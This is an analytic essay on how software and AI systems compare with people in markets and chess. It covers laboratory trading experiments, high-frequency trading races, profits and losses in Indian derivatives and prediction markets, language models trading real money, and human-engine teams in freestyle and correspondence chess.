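A software seller that acts every five seconds is still asking 239. A buyer who waits gets a much better price from the fast seller. In a balanced market, an agent loses less by being impatient because other agents are also ready to trade, and a fast agent can be the first to accept a person's careless offer.

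The experiment does not isolate the effect of speed. Following IBM's design, the slow agents ignored quotes that nobody accepted, while the fast ones adjusted their prices in response. The slow agents were therefore more patient both because they were slower and because they ignored those quotes. A fast agent with a rule for holding out might avoid the problem, so the result points to a risk in combining speed with ZIP's way of making concessions.

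People also learned during the sessions. Slow agents buying from human sellers at first seemed to earn more than human buyers did, but this advantage shrank by about a fifth of its original size in each period and was gone by the end. The fast agents recovered some of their losses, but far from all. People adjusted to a simple agent within eight periods of two and a half minutes, whereas poker professionals needed thousands of hands to look for weaknesses in their software opponents.

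### Students, simple rules and real traders

Most of the human traders in these experiments were students with a few minutes of practice. The four sessions with professionals are the only direct evidence about more experienced traders, and they are hard to interpret. Two used the faulty AA agents, and the other two used ZIP agents limited to one order at a time. The best trader in each session won an iPad and the others won nothing, which rewards taking risks more than earning a steady profit. However, professionals kept prices closer to equilibrium than students did when trading with ZIP agents, so experience probably helps. No later session tested professionals against a corrected agent.

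The task also left out much of what professionals know. The experimenters told each trader whether to buy or sell and what every unit was worth, so the traders acted like brokers carrying out a client's instructions. A trader who invests a firm's own money has to judge what an asset is worth, decide how much to risk and sometimes stay out of the market. The agents faced none of these decisions, and the rules prevented them from making a loss. Their wins are evidence that software can get a good price for a given order at least as well as a novice can.

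The agents were primitive compared with the software that firms use. Even the fastest waited a tenth of a second between actions. Cartlidge and Cliff mention a US exchange that in 2016 routed orders through 38 miles of cable to delay them by 350 millionths of a second, because even a delay that short reduces the advantage of the fastest firms. The profits of those firms are better evidence about modern systems than ZIP's profits against students.

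What people know about their opponents can also affect the results. Foresight describes 18 sessions that Jens Grossklags and Carsten Schmidt ran, six with people only and 12 that also included a simple trading program. Markets with the program were more efficient than human-only markets when the researchers told people about it, and less efficient when they kept it secret. Participants in Wuhan, like real traders, knew that agents might be present.

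### Language models in Smith's market

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) recreated one of Smith's 1962 market experiments with general-purpose models as traders. In each run, the 11 buyers and 11 sellers were all copies of one model. Each trader received instructions to maximise profit, its own value or cost, and the history of quotes and trades. In each of five rounds, software picked a trader at random up to 300 times and let it post a price. The equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. The table shows averages for the last round over ten runs per model, next to Smith's single session with people.

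| Traders | Trades | Typical distance from $2.00 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 1962 | 6 | $0.07 | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $0.23 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $0.31 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $0.56 | 72% |

Only the smallest model produced prices that moved steadily towards equilibrium, as human traders had. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) had already found differences between models and people in experimental asset markets.

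GPT-5.4 had the opposite problem to the fast agents in Wuhan. It usually improved on the best price by a single cent and waited until the gap between bids and offers had almost closed. Closing a $2 gap this way takes 200 of the 300 turns, so many rounds ended before profitable trades could happen. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might have led to more trades, so the limit may partly explain the low efficiency. Smith's participants had no limit on turns and could call out prices at any time.

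When the other side had posted the first price, GPT-5.4 almost always opened by quoting exactly its own value or cost, which left it no profit if someone accepted. An opponent who knew this could post an extreme price first and learn the model's value or cost from its reply.

Because each model traded only with copies of itself, its efficiency is weak evidence of what it would earn from people. Refusing to concede reduces earnings when everyone does it, but it could be profitable against impatient opponents, as it was for the slow monopolists in Wuhan. Testing this would require the design IBM used in 2001, with each model trading in the same market as a human twin.

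## Profits and losses in real markets

In real markets, unlike in the laboratory, traders who use software often also have more capital, better data and lower fees, so profits and losses alone do not show what the software contributed. But the sums are much larger than in any experiment, and the people are risking their own savings.

### Who won and lost in Indian derivatives

One of the most complete records is Patankar and Rath's August 2026 study for India's securities regulator, SEBI. It covers everyone who traded equity derivatives on the country's two main exchanges in the two years to March 2026, 10.6 million traders in the first year and 8.8 million in the second. Most of the gains and losses came from options, which give the holder a right to buy or sell at a fixed price up to an expiry date. In the second year, 59% of turnover in index options took place on the day the option expired,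 when a small move in the index can multiply an option's price or wipe it out.

Individuals lost about ₹170,100 crore before costs. A crore is 10 million, so this is ₹1.7 trillion, or roughly $20 billion at ₹86 to the dollar. Proprietary firms, which trade with their own money, gained about ₹90,400 crore (₹904 billion). The table splits each group by whether its members placed any algorithmic orders in a year.

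| Group | With algorithmic orders, ₹ billion | Without, ₹ billion | Total, ₹ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary firms | +895 | +10 | +904 |
| Foreign investors | +447 | +3 | +450 |
| Companies and trusts | +108 | +34 | +142 |
| Mutual funds | +82 | 0 | +82 |
| Partnerships | +73 | +4 | +77 |
| Individuals | −517 | −1,184 | −1,701 |

When a few smaller groups are included, the gains and losses add up to zero, apart from rounding. Among proprietary firms and foreign investors, those that used algorithms made about 99% of the profits.

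The classification is too loose to establish that this was a transfer from people to machines, though it looks like one. A firm whose staff made every decision by hand and sent one automated order in a year would count as algorithmic. About 15% of individuals also count as algorithmic, and they lost ₹517 billion. Many of them had probably never used a trading program. Brokers automatically close their clients' one-day positions, typically after 3:20 p.m., and the data record this as an algorithmic order. The group accounts for 30% of individuals' losses, about twice its share of traders, perhaps because people who leave positions for the broker to close tend to be active day traders.

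Profits were also very unequal among the firms. In the second year, the ten proprietary firms with the highest turnover earned ₹331 billion, about 75% of all proprietary profits. They accounted for 85% of proprietary turnover in options, so they seem to have earned more by trading more, not by making an unusually large profit on each trade. By contrast, the 20 individuals with the highest turnover lost a little money in total.

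Some of the money that individuals lost went to charges rather than to other traders. In a sample covering about 90% of these individuals, 87.7% lost money after costs in the second year, and their net loss was ₹917 billion. Brokerage, taxes and other charges came to about ₹250 billion, more than a quarter of that loss. The winners' figures are also incomplete measures of profit, because a hedger's gain on derivatives may offset a loss on shares that the study does not count. Foreign investors accounted for only about 7% of turnover but held a quarter to a third of open positions, which Patankar and Rath take as a sign that they were mainly hedging or holding for longer periods.

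### How a fast firm picks off a stale price

Proprietary firms include market makers, which continuously offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. Suppose a market maker offers 1,000 shares at £10.00, and a jump in the index shows every firm that they are now worth £10.02. The offer is now stale, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it while other firms send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so if a buy order arrives before the cancellation, its sender gains £20 at the market maker's expense.

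If five firms are equally fast and one of them made the offer, that firm's cancellation arrives first one time in five. Its expected loss is £16, and each of the other four expects to gain £4. A slower market maker would lose the £20 every time. Market makers have to recover these losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which other investors pay.

When traders race to act on the same quote, ordinary market data show only the winner. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. An average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). A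 person takes about 200 milliseconds to react, at least 20,000 times as long, so nobody can compete in these races by hand.

The average race was worth only about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner would have lost money within a second. But races made up 22% of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of them and also lost 87%, because they entered so many. These six did about 80% of the buying and selling against stale prices, while other participants had posted 58% of those prices. *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026) cites a study of dark pools, private venues that take their prices from public exchanges. The study found that when those prices were out of date, fast traders were on the profitable side of 96% to 99% of trades.

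Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races between fast firms cost investors 0.0042% of trading volume, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. An exchange could prevent these races by collecting orders for a short interval and processing them together, which the researchers calculate would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Extrapolating from nine weeks of data from one exchange, they estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide. But trading costs fell as markets became electronic, so slow investors may lose to fast firms in races and still pay less overall than they did when people ran the trading floors.

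### Why rank matters more than speed

In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (2017), Baron, Brogaard and colleagues used firms' revenues to test Harris's point that electronic traders need only be faster than their rivals. They studied 16 high-frequency trading firms in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. They measured a firm's reaction time each month as almost the shortest delay between someone accepting one of its posted prices and the firm sending an order of its own for the same share.

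The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. The average for the top five fell from above 1,280 microseconds to nearly the same level. These improvements did not raise revenue for all of the firms, because revenue depended on a firm's speed rank rather than its absolute speed. The five fastest firms, especially the fastest, earned much more than the others. The industry's revenue stayed just as concentrated as new firms entered, since the newcomers were usually slower and more likely to leave.

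Fast firms might do better because of their staff and strategies rather than their speed. To separate these effects, Baron and colleagues studied two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its data centre. Firms that then moved up the speed ranking improved their results relative to those that moved down. Because firms chose whether to buy the upgrade, this is weaker evidence about speed than a randomised experiment would give, but stronger than a comparison of different firms.

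The fastest firms did not earn more per krona traded. They earned more because they won more trades, much like the large Indian firms. This can make profits remarkably steady. The American firm Virtu reported only one losing day in 1,238, although its chief executive said that just 51% or 52% of its trades made money. Suppose a firm wins or loses the same amount on each trade, wins 51.5% of the time, and makes n independent trades in a day. Its expected profit, measured in standard deviations of the day's result, is about

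0.03 × √n.

If a trading firm's average profit per trade is 3% of the standard deviation per trade, then with 10,000 trades a day its expected daily profit is 3 times the standard deviation of that daily profit, and it should have a losing day only about once in 740. With 100 trades a day the ratio is 0.3, and the firm should lose money on nearly four days in ten. This calculation assumes that trades are independent and equal in size, which real trades are not. Even so, a person with the same edge could not place enough orders to match the firm's result with 10,000 trades.

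### Faster still

Races have since become harder to measure from outside. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), the most common gap between an event and a very fast reaction was about 29 microseconds. Almost all of that was message travel time to and from the exchange's computers, since the firms needed only a few microseconds to decide. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines the Chicago exchange CME, whose public data also omit failed attempts. No later study in this line of research has replaced the London figures on who wins and loses.

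A dispute at the German derivatives exchange Eurex concerns even smaller time differences. Some firms used "speculative triggering", in which they started sending an order before knowing whether they wanted it, then withdrew it nanoseconds later if they didn't. Mosaic Finance, a Paris trading firm, says that competitors broke the rules by using malformed messages to do this. According to Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say*, Mosaic's own tests suggested a gain of up to 6.4 nanoseconds and a fourfold increase in the chance of being first. Mosaic has a financial interest in the dispute, and Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports that Eurex denies that corrupted messages swamped its systems.

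Cryptocurrency markets followed the same course at slower speeds. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) measured arbitrage, which exploits inconsistent prices through a series of linked trades. On the exchange Binance, the most common delay between the first and second trade fell from 70–80 milliseconds to under 10, while the profit per series declined. More competition is the likely reason. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares such races to a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm has to pay for speed or lose money to faster rivals, but no firm has an advantage once all of them have paid.

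### Decisions that take months

Trading a few microseconds faster does not help an investor who holds shares for months. Studies of investment funds provide better evidence about judgement over such periods. Systematic funds trade by fixed rules with little daily intervention, while managers of discretionary funds decide case by case.

In *Man vs. Machine* (2017), Campbell Harvey and colleagues compared systematic and discretionary hedge funds, classifying them by the wording of their descriptions. From 1996 to 2014, the two kinds performed about equally well after adjustment for risk. Most of the researchers worked for Man Group, a large manager of systematic funds, so they had an interest in showing that investors had no reason to avoid such funds. Even so, the result is far from the one-sided outcomes in chess or in races to trade at stale prices.

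Simona Abis (2020), in a paper also called *Man vs. Machine*, compared quantitative and discretionary American share funds. She found that quantitative funds held shares in more companies, concentrated on picking shares, and did relatively well when the economy was growing. Discretionary funds switched between picking shares and timing the market, did relatively well in downturns, and favoured companies about which less information was available. One would expect human judgement to be useful in downturns and with such companies, since past data are a poor guide to a crisis and there is little data on an obscure company.

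Such comparisons cannot detect small differences. Suppose one fund earns an average of 5% a year and another 3%, and that the returns of each vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference averages 2 points with a standard deviation of about 14, so it would take

(2 × 14.1 / 2)² ≈ 200 years

for the average difference to reach two standard errors. Researchers can pool hundreds of funds, but this helps less than it might because many funds rise and fall together. By contrast, the Sharpe ratio, which divides average return by its variability over a year, was about 11 for the top tenth of firms in the Swedish study. At that level, less than two weeks of trading would be enough to distinguish a firm's results from zero.

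Both fund studies also predate today's language models. Neither strictly compares people with machines, because people write the rules of systematic funds and discretionary managers use computers for research.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The events settle within days or months, so researchers can calculate everyone's profit exactly. Ignoring fees and sales before settlement, the average profit per contract is

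share of contracts that pay − average price paid.

A trader who is right 55% of the time makes money at 50 cents and loses heavily at 85.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymised records that the exchange Kalshi supplied from its election markets for the month before the US election of November 2024. The table groups traders by how many trades they made.

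| Trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Return per dollar traded, after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Only the most active group made money. Someone who makes over 5,000 trades in a month is probably using software, though the data do not identify which traders did. The result also depends partly on the outcome of one election. The most active traders had put about two-thirds of their money on Republican positions, while people who traded once had put 72% on Democratic ones. Had Kamala Harris won, the gap between the two groups would have been smaller and might have reversed. However, most of the volume from traders with more than 100 trades came from accounts that bet on both sides of a contract, which limits how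 much their results depended on who won.

Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket, a larger exchange that covers many kinds of event. They found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Winners tended to post prices and wait for others to accept them, while losers accepted the prices on offer. Pew Research Center (2026) found that in six weeks of 2026 the average trader spent just over $600 and lost less than $2, though 9% of accounts lost more than $1,000.

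Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarises a study by Joshua Della Vedova that separates forecasting from getting a good price. Automated traders on Polymarket picked the right side 49.9% of the time and earned $133 million, while casual traders picked it 51.3% of the time and lost money. If their trades were of similar size, the formula above implies that the automated traders paid less than about 50 cents for a typical contract and the casual traders more than 51. On average, the automated traders bought more than eight days before a contract settled and the casual traders about three. Traders who waited were right more often because more was known by then, but prices already reflected that information.

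Software can also profit without predicting the outcome. If a "yes" contract costs 48 cents and the matching "no" costs 49, buying both costs 97 cents and always pays $1. DL News' *Polymarket users lost millions of dollars to ‘bot-like’ bettors* reports that people or programs exploiting mispriced bets made $40 million on Polymarket in a year.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) followed Polymarket's five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin for about a day. Accounts that regularly posted prices gained $45,300, while ordinary accounts lost $66,700. More than 90% of the regular posters' profit came from contracts they held until settlement. They profited mainly by holding the side that others had made too cheap, rather than from the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders also paid a 1.8% fee when they accepted a posted price, but not when they posted one.

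### Why nobody can count the bots

None of these studies had direct evidence of which accounts were run by programs. In most of the Polymarket work, "bot" means an account that trades very often. The Edge Singapore reports a Bloomberg analysis that used Della Vedova's definition and found that the typical bot made 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for other accounts. The bots' combined profit was $131 million, close to Della Vedova's figure. The two figures are not independent, because both analyses sorted accounts on the same exchange by the same rule.

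Trading frequency is a poor way to tell bots from people, because it misclassifies people who trade often and programs that wait for a few good opportunities. One trader may also run several accounts. Some activity is wash trading, in which people buy and sell the same contracts to make a market look active. Beyoud (2025) reports an estimate that it made up a quarter of Polymarket's trading over three years. Finance Magnates' *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less* notes that Kalshi's public record of trades has no account identifiers, so outsiders cannot sort its accounts by frequency.

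Skill is equally hard to tell from luck. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a test that randomly reversed each account's bets 10,000 times, keeping the events, prices and bet sizes the same. About 3% of accounts passed by doing better than 95% of their random versions. Some would have passed by luck, since one account in twenty should pass even if nobody has any skill. But 44% of those that passed on one set of events passed again on another, far more than would be expected by luck.

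The test cannot distinguish inside information from skill, so even these accounts may not have forecast well from public information. In April 2026 US prosecutors charged a soldier with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. The test also covers only accounts that traded in at least ten events, so it would exclude an insider who bet on only one.

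### Language models trading with real money

If general-purpose models can forecast about as well as the best people, we might expect them to make money in these markets. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received the current prices, its holdings and its recent results. It could search the web, keep notes and trade, but could not put more than 15% of its account into one market. No person could overrule it. From 9 February the models also traded real money on Polymarket, where they could choose from all available markets instead of a fixed list.

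| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | no trades |

All six models lost money on Kalshi, and all five that traded on Polymarket lost a little there. The smaller losses on Polymarket are weak evidence of better choices, because the models had only four weeks there and some traded little. Grok 4.20, for example, made 18 trades. But over roughly the same weeks, their Kalshi accounts lost about another 10% of the starting money on average, so the shorter period alone does not explain the difference.

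A model can forecast fairly well and still lose money, because it trades only when its forecast differs from the market price. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance of an event, the model forecasts 70%, and the true probability in such cases is usually much closer to the market's, say 62%. If the buying and selling prices are 4 cents apart, the model pays 62 cents for a contract worth 62 cents and earns nothing, before fees. If it then sells at 58 cents, it loses 4 cents. Zhang and colleagues say that gaps of 2 to 5 cents are common, so frequent trading can be expensive even without bad forecasts.

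Trading costs cannot fully explain the losses, since Grok 4.1 Fast made the fewest trades and lost the most. In the first five weeks, only 15% of its settled positions made money, compared with 52% for Grok 4.20. More web searching was not associated with better results. Luck also mattered over so short a period. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February but finished 20% behind.

The experiment included no human traders with the same starting money and restrictions, so it doesn't show that people would have done better. The losses on Kalshi's election markets can't be used for the comparison, because they are measured per dollar traded, not per dollar of starting money.

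Four newer models entered in March, but they traded for only three days and with simulated money. Their results on Kalshi ranged from a gain of 1.2% to a loss of 4.1%. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Simulated orders always went through, whereas the exchange often rejected real ones because nobody would take the other side. Three days is also too short a period to judge the models. All ten models are older than the systems that matched the best human forecasters later in 2026.

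### What the software contributes

*Prediction Arena* comes closest to showing what software can earn without help, because it gave every model the same capital, information and instructions and then left the models alone. The profitable programs in other markets were not isolated in this way. Aquilina and colleagues list what firms buy to win races to trade first, including microwave links, special hardware, space beside the exchange's computers and direct data feeds. They suggest that skilled people may matter most, and the programs may be quite simple.

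In the US share market in 2015 and 2016, two identical trading programs would have earned very different amounts depending on which data feed their owners paid for. Firms with direct feeds from the exchanges received a new price within tens of microseconds, according to *Engineered Simultaneity*, while firms that relied on the combined public feed waited about 1,128 microseconds. The public feed has since become faster.

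Some kinds of automated profit do not depend on speed. Only about half of the Swedish high-frequency firms reacted at close to the fastest possible speed, and the rest may have used their computers to analyse more information. On Polymarket, the frequent traders gained most from buying days earlier than others, which a person could also do. But a person could hardly watch thousands of contracts at once and keep revising an offer on each.

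Part of the Indian firms' profit probably depended less on software than on who was trading with them. About 35% of the people who traded derivatives over the two years owned no shares at the end, and most of what they traded was close to expiry. A skilled human dealer could also have made money by selling them overpriced options, as dealers did before computers. Software lets a few firms do this with millions of customers a day. The SEBI figures do not show how much smaller the individuals' losses would have been if they had traded against people.

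## Humans and machines playing as a team

A person who can no longer beat a machine may still be able to compete by teaming up with one. The person gets help from the software and may overrule it. Chess has the longest record of these human-machine teams, which players call centaurs.

In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each used a computer. It ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. Kasparov (2010) explains in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Both matches were short, so luck may have contributed. But in a zero-sum contest, help given to both players cannot benefit both, and here it seems to have benefited the weaker player.

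### Freestyle chess

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any help, including computers, books, club mates and grandmasters. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* calls computer use almost mandatory. About 50 teams entered the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, and grandmasters and leading computer teams joined in the next round. Each side had 60 minutes per game plus 15 seconds per move. Hydra, the computer that beat Michael Adams the same year, was eliminated before the quarter-finals.

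The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1381. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1685 should score less than one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They ran several engines on three ordinary computers and usually chose up to three candidate moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each partner explored different moves, and they compared the engines' evaluations of the most promising ones. They also knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain types of position, and tried to look further ahead than the engines had calculated.

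In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov with one win and three draws. In the game they won, they played an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of computer games, using a move order they expected Dobrov to answer in the usual way. He did, and after 16 moves they had two minutes more on their clock than at the start.

Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process was better than a strong player with a machine and a worse process. One tournament, with only one decisive game in its final, is weak evidence for this. The amateurs' opening preparation was also a form of chess knowledge, not just skill at handling computers.

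Later tournaments are better evidence that playing strength counted for little. About 20 titled players played in the qualifier for the sixth event, in 2007. Nickel reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that none of the grandmasters scored the 5½ points out of 8 needed in practice to advance. An engine running on 32 processors did very well in that qualifier but came only sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich won the final with his wife Iweta, an expert on one of the openings, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007).

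### Comparing teams with engines alone

Tournament results depend on who enters, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves instead. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) covers 129 games from three freestyle finals in 2007 and 2008, and 84 games between leading engines of the time. A later engine, Rybka 3, evaluated every reasonable move in each position. A statistical model then calculated a rating from how the players' moves differed from the ones Rybka rated best.

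| Games | Rating, all moves | Rating, first 60 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 | 3112 |
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 | 3056 |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 | 3096 |

The teams led the engines of their own time by 121 points, which corresponds to an expected score of 67%. However, the engines' games went on much longer. When Regan and colleagues counted only the first 60 moves of each game, the lead fell to 56 points, or an expected score of 58%. The smaller lead is about 2.6 standard errors above zero, so it is probably real. By 2013 engines playing alone had almost reached the level of the earlier teams.

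Unequal equipment may explain part of the lead. Each engine ran on a single processor core, while the teams could use several computers. But the engines had more thinking time than most freestyle players.

The choice of engine to judge the moves also matters, because many of the teams had used earlier versions of Rybka. Regan therefore used a different engine, Stockfish 4, for a larger comparison in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which covered 850 tournament performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by engines from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's first choice, but they did slightly worse than the engines on average error size. Their high match rate may partly reflect their style, because Regan and colleagues found that teams steered games towards positions with only one good move, which any strong player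 is likely to find.

A 2014 tournament, described by Nickel (2014) in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, compared teams with engines more directly. Its 30 entrants could choose in each round whether to play as a team or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, teams had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. Their score of 55.7% corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points and is just under two standard errors above an even result. However, teams had White, who moves first, in more than half of these games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so they would have scored about 54% with equal numbers of each.

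Thirty of the 96 games were against a private engine that ran on unusually powerful computers. The teams and that engine each won four of those games and drew the other 22, so the teams' entire lead came from games against other engines. More computing power may therefore have made up for the lack of a person. A team led by Anson Williams won the event, but in a preliminary analysis Regan and colleagues found that the teams' moves were no better than those of current engines playing alone.

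One of the human partner's jobs was to decide which engine to trust when two disagreed. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) points out that a program can now make this choice too.

### Correspondence chess

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to consult engines. Players may take days over a move, so they have far more time to add something to the engines' analysis. In the final of the ICCF's 32nd world championship, 119 of the 136 games were draws, according to Slashdot's *Why Correspondence Chess Is Still Popular Among Elite Players* (2022), which summarises a New York Times article. Human error decided some of the others. The champion, Jon Edwards, finished with two more wins than losses and writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) that one of his wins resulted from a clerical error.

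The next final, which ended in August 2025, had 126 draws and 10 wins, according to Tani (2025) in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. All ten wins were awarded because the former champion Aleksandr Dronov had died, and the ten players who received them shared the title. Dronov's other six opponents had evidently drawn with him already, so becoming champion depended on having an unfinished game against him when he died.

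The ICCF could find only 15 qualified players willing to take part in the 34th final, instead of the usual 17. By August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, and all of them were draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

Leading correspondence players have nevertheless argued that they add something to the engine's play. Edwards cites one of his earlier wins. A published opening guide recommended castling. Engines also favoured it because it left White a pawn ahead, but the resulting endgame was a certain draw. He found a rook move that led to a different endgame, which he won. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new 12th move that seemed to lose a piece unless an engine searched deeply. He says that a human came up with the idea and the computer confirmed it.

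Edwards thinks such chances have become rare since engines adopted neural networks. In the 32nd final he devised a four-step plan to force an opponent's pawn forward until the defence collapsed. The first steps took dozens of moves, but the next would have taken more than 50 without a capture or pawn move, which would have let his opponent claim a draw. He tried another approach, but the game was drawn.

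Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, was more confident in his interview with Nastasio (2018), *Talking modern correspondence chess*. He said that he still used a computer from 2008, that players who merely copied an engine's moves would not get to the top, and that AlphaZero would not beat him in a correspondence game. But he expected that players would soon be able to prepare a set of safe openings and never lose, which would help explain the recent finals. A contributor to the forum thread *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* argues that human understanding still decides games at lower levels, where opponents defend less well.

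### Why draws leave the question open

The almost universal draws could mean that people add nothing, or that they improve the play a little but not enough to defeat an opponent with a strong engine. If chess is a draw with good play, even a much better player cannot force a win against someone who makes no serious mistakes.

Small advantages are also very hard to measure when nearly every game is drawn. Draws made up about 98% of games in many events by late 2025, according to Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*. Suppose a team plays an engine, draws 98% of the games, wins 1.5% and loses 0.5%. It wins three times as often as it loses, but its expected score is only 50.5%. The standard deviation per game is about 0.07, so for the lead to reach two standard errors, the match would need about

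(2 × 0.0705 / 0.005)² ≈ 800 games.

A world championship final has 136 games and takes years. The teams also play only each other, so even a clear win would show only that one team was better than another.

A match that could settle the question would give a team and an unaided engine the same software, hardware, opening database and time. The games would start from positions on the border between a draw and a win, where a small improvement could change the result, and the two sides would play each position twice, swapping colours. The human partners would need a reward for winning. Including teams with a novice human partner would help show whether any advantage came from chess knowledge. The 2014 tournament is the closest published approximation, but its hardware was unequal and its engines are long out of date.

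The ICCF has looked for ways to make its events more decisive. In November 2025 it began a 13-player trial of a scoring system in which a player who draws with more material on the board gets three points and the opponent gets one. This might separate players who now tie, but it rewards a goal other than checkmate. The ICCF's rules committee also discussed a division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support, according to the federation's *Report of the Rules Director*.

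### Experiments on human-AI combinations

Researchers have tested combinations of people and AI on many tasks besides chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. These experiments supplied 370 comparisons of a combination with people alone and AI alone. To put different tasks on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is approximately

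g = (combination's average − comparison average) / standard deviation.

Teams of people and machines did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 points. The second comparison matters more in a contest, because an opponent can enter the machine alone.

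The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but adding a person reduced performance when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Combining the two also reduced performance when the task was to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27). It seemed to improve performance when the task was to create something such as text or images (g = 0.19), although that gain was within the margin of error.

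Most of these experiments used AI from before the current generation of language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse newer studies of generative AI. By October 2026 the agents had extracted 1,955 comparisons with people alone from 420 papers, and the result was similar, with a g of 0.53. In the only 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This loss is larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap, so it is not clear that combinations have become less useful.

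These averages have some weaknesses. The better of two measured scores tends to be a little too high by chance, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Few of the tasks were contests. Peer-reviewed studies also take time to publish, so the results may lag behind the newest models.

In the newer studies, teams of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In the older experiments, the person usually saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. The newer finding is a correlation and may be due to other differences between the studies, but it suggests that having a person review everything is a poor way to use people.

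Evidence from a competitive task in 2026 is consistent with the averages. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, debaters coached by an AI did better than uncoached debaters but worse than the AI. However, the coached debaters had learned from the AI in advance and did not work with it during the conversations.

### When a human partner helps

To contribute to the team, a person needs information that the machine lacks. Cramton and Stephen had a good idea of which line Dobrov would choose, and Morrow searched opponents' old games for openings that nobody had tested properly against them. This information becomes less valuable when others can get it. Edwards notes that players can now look up nearly every opponent's past games and consult a database that evaluates opening moves.

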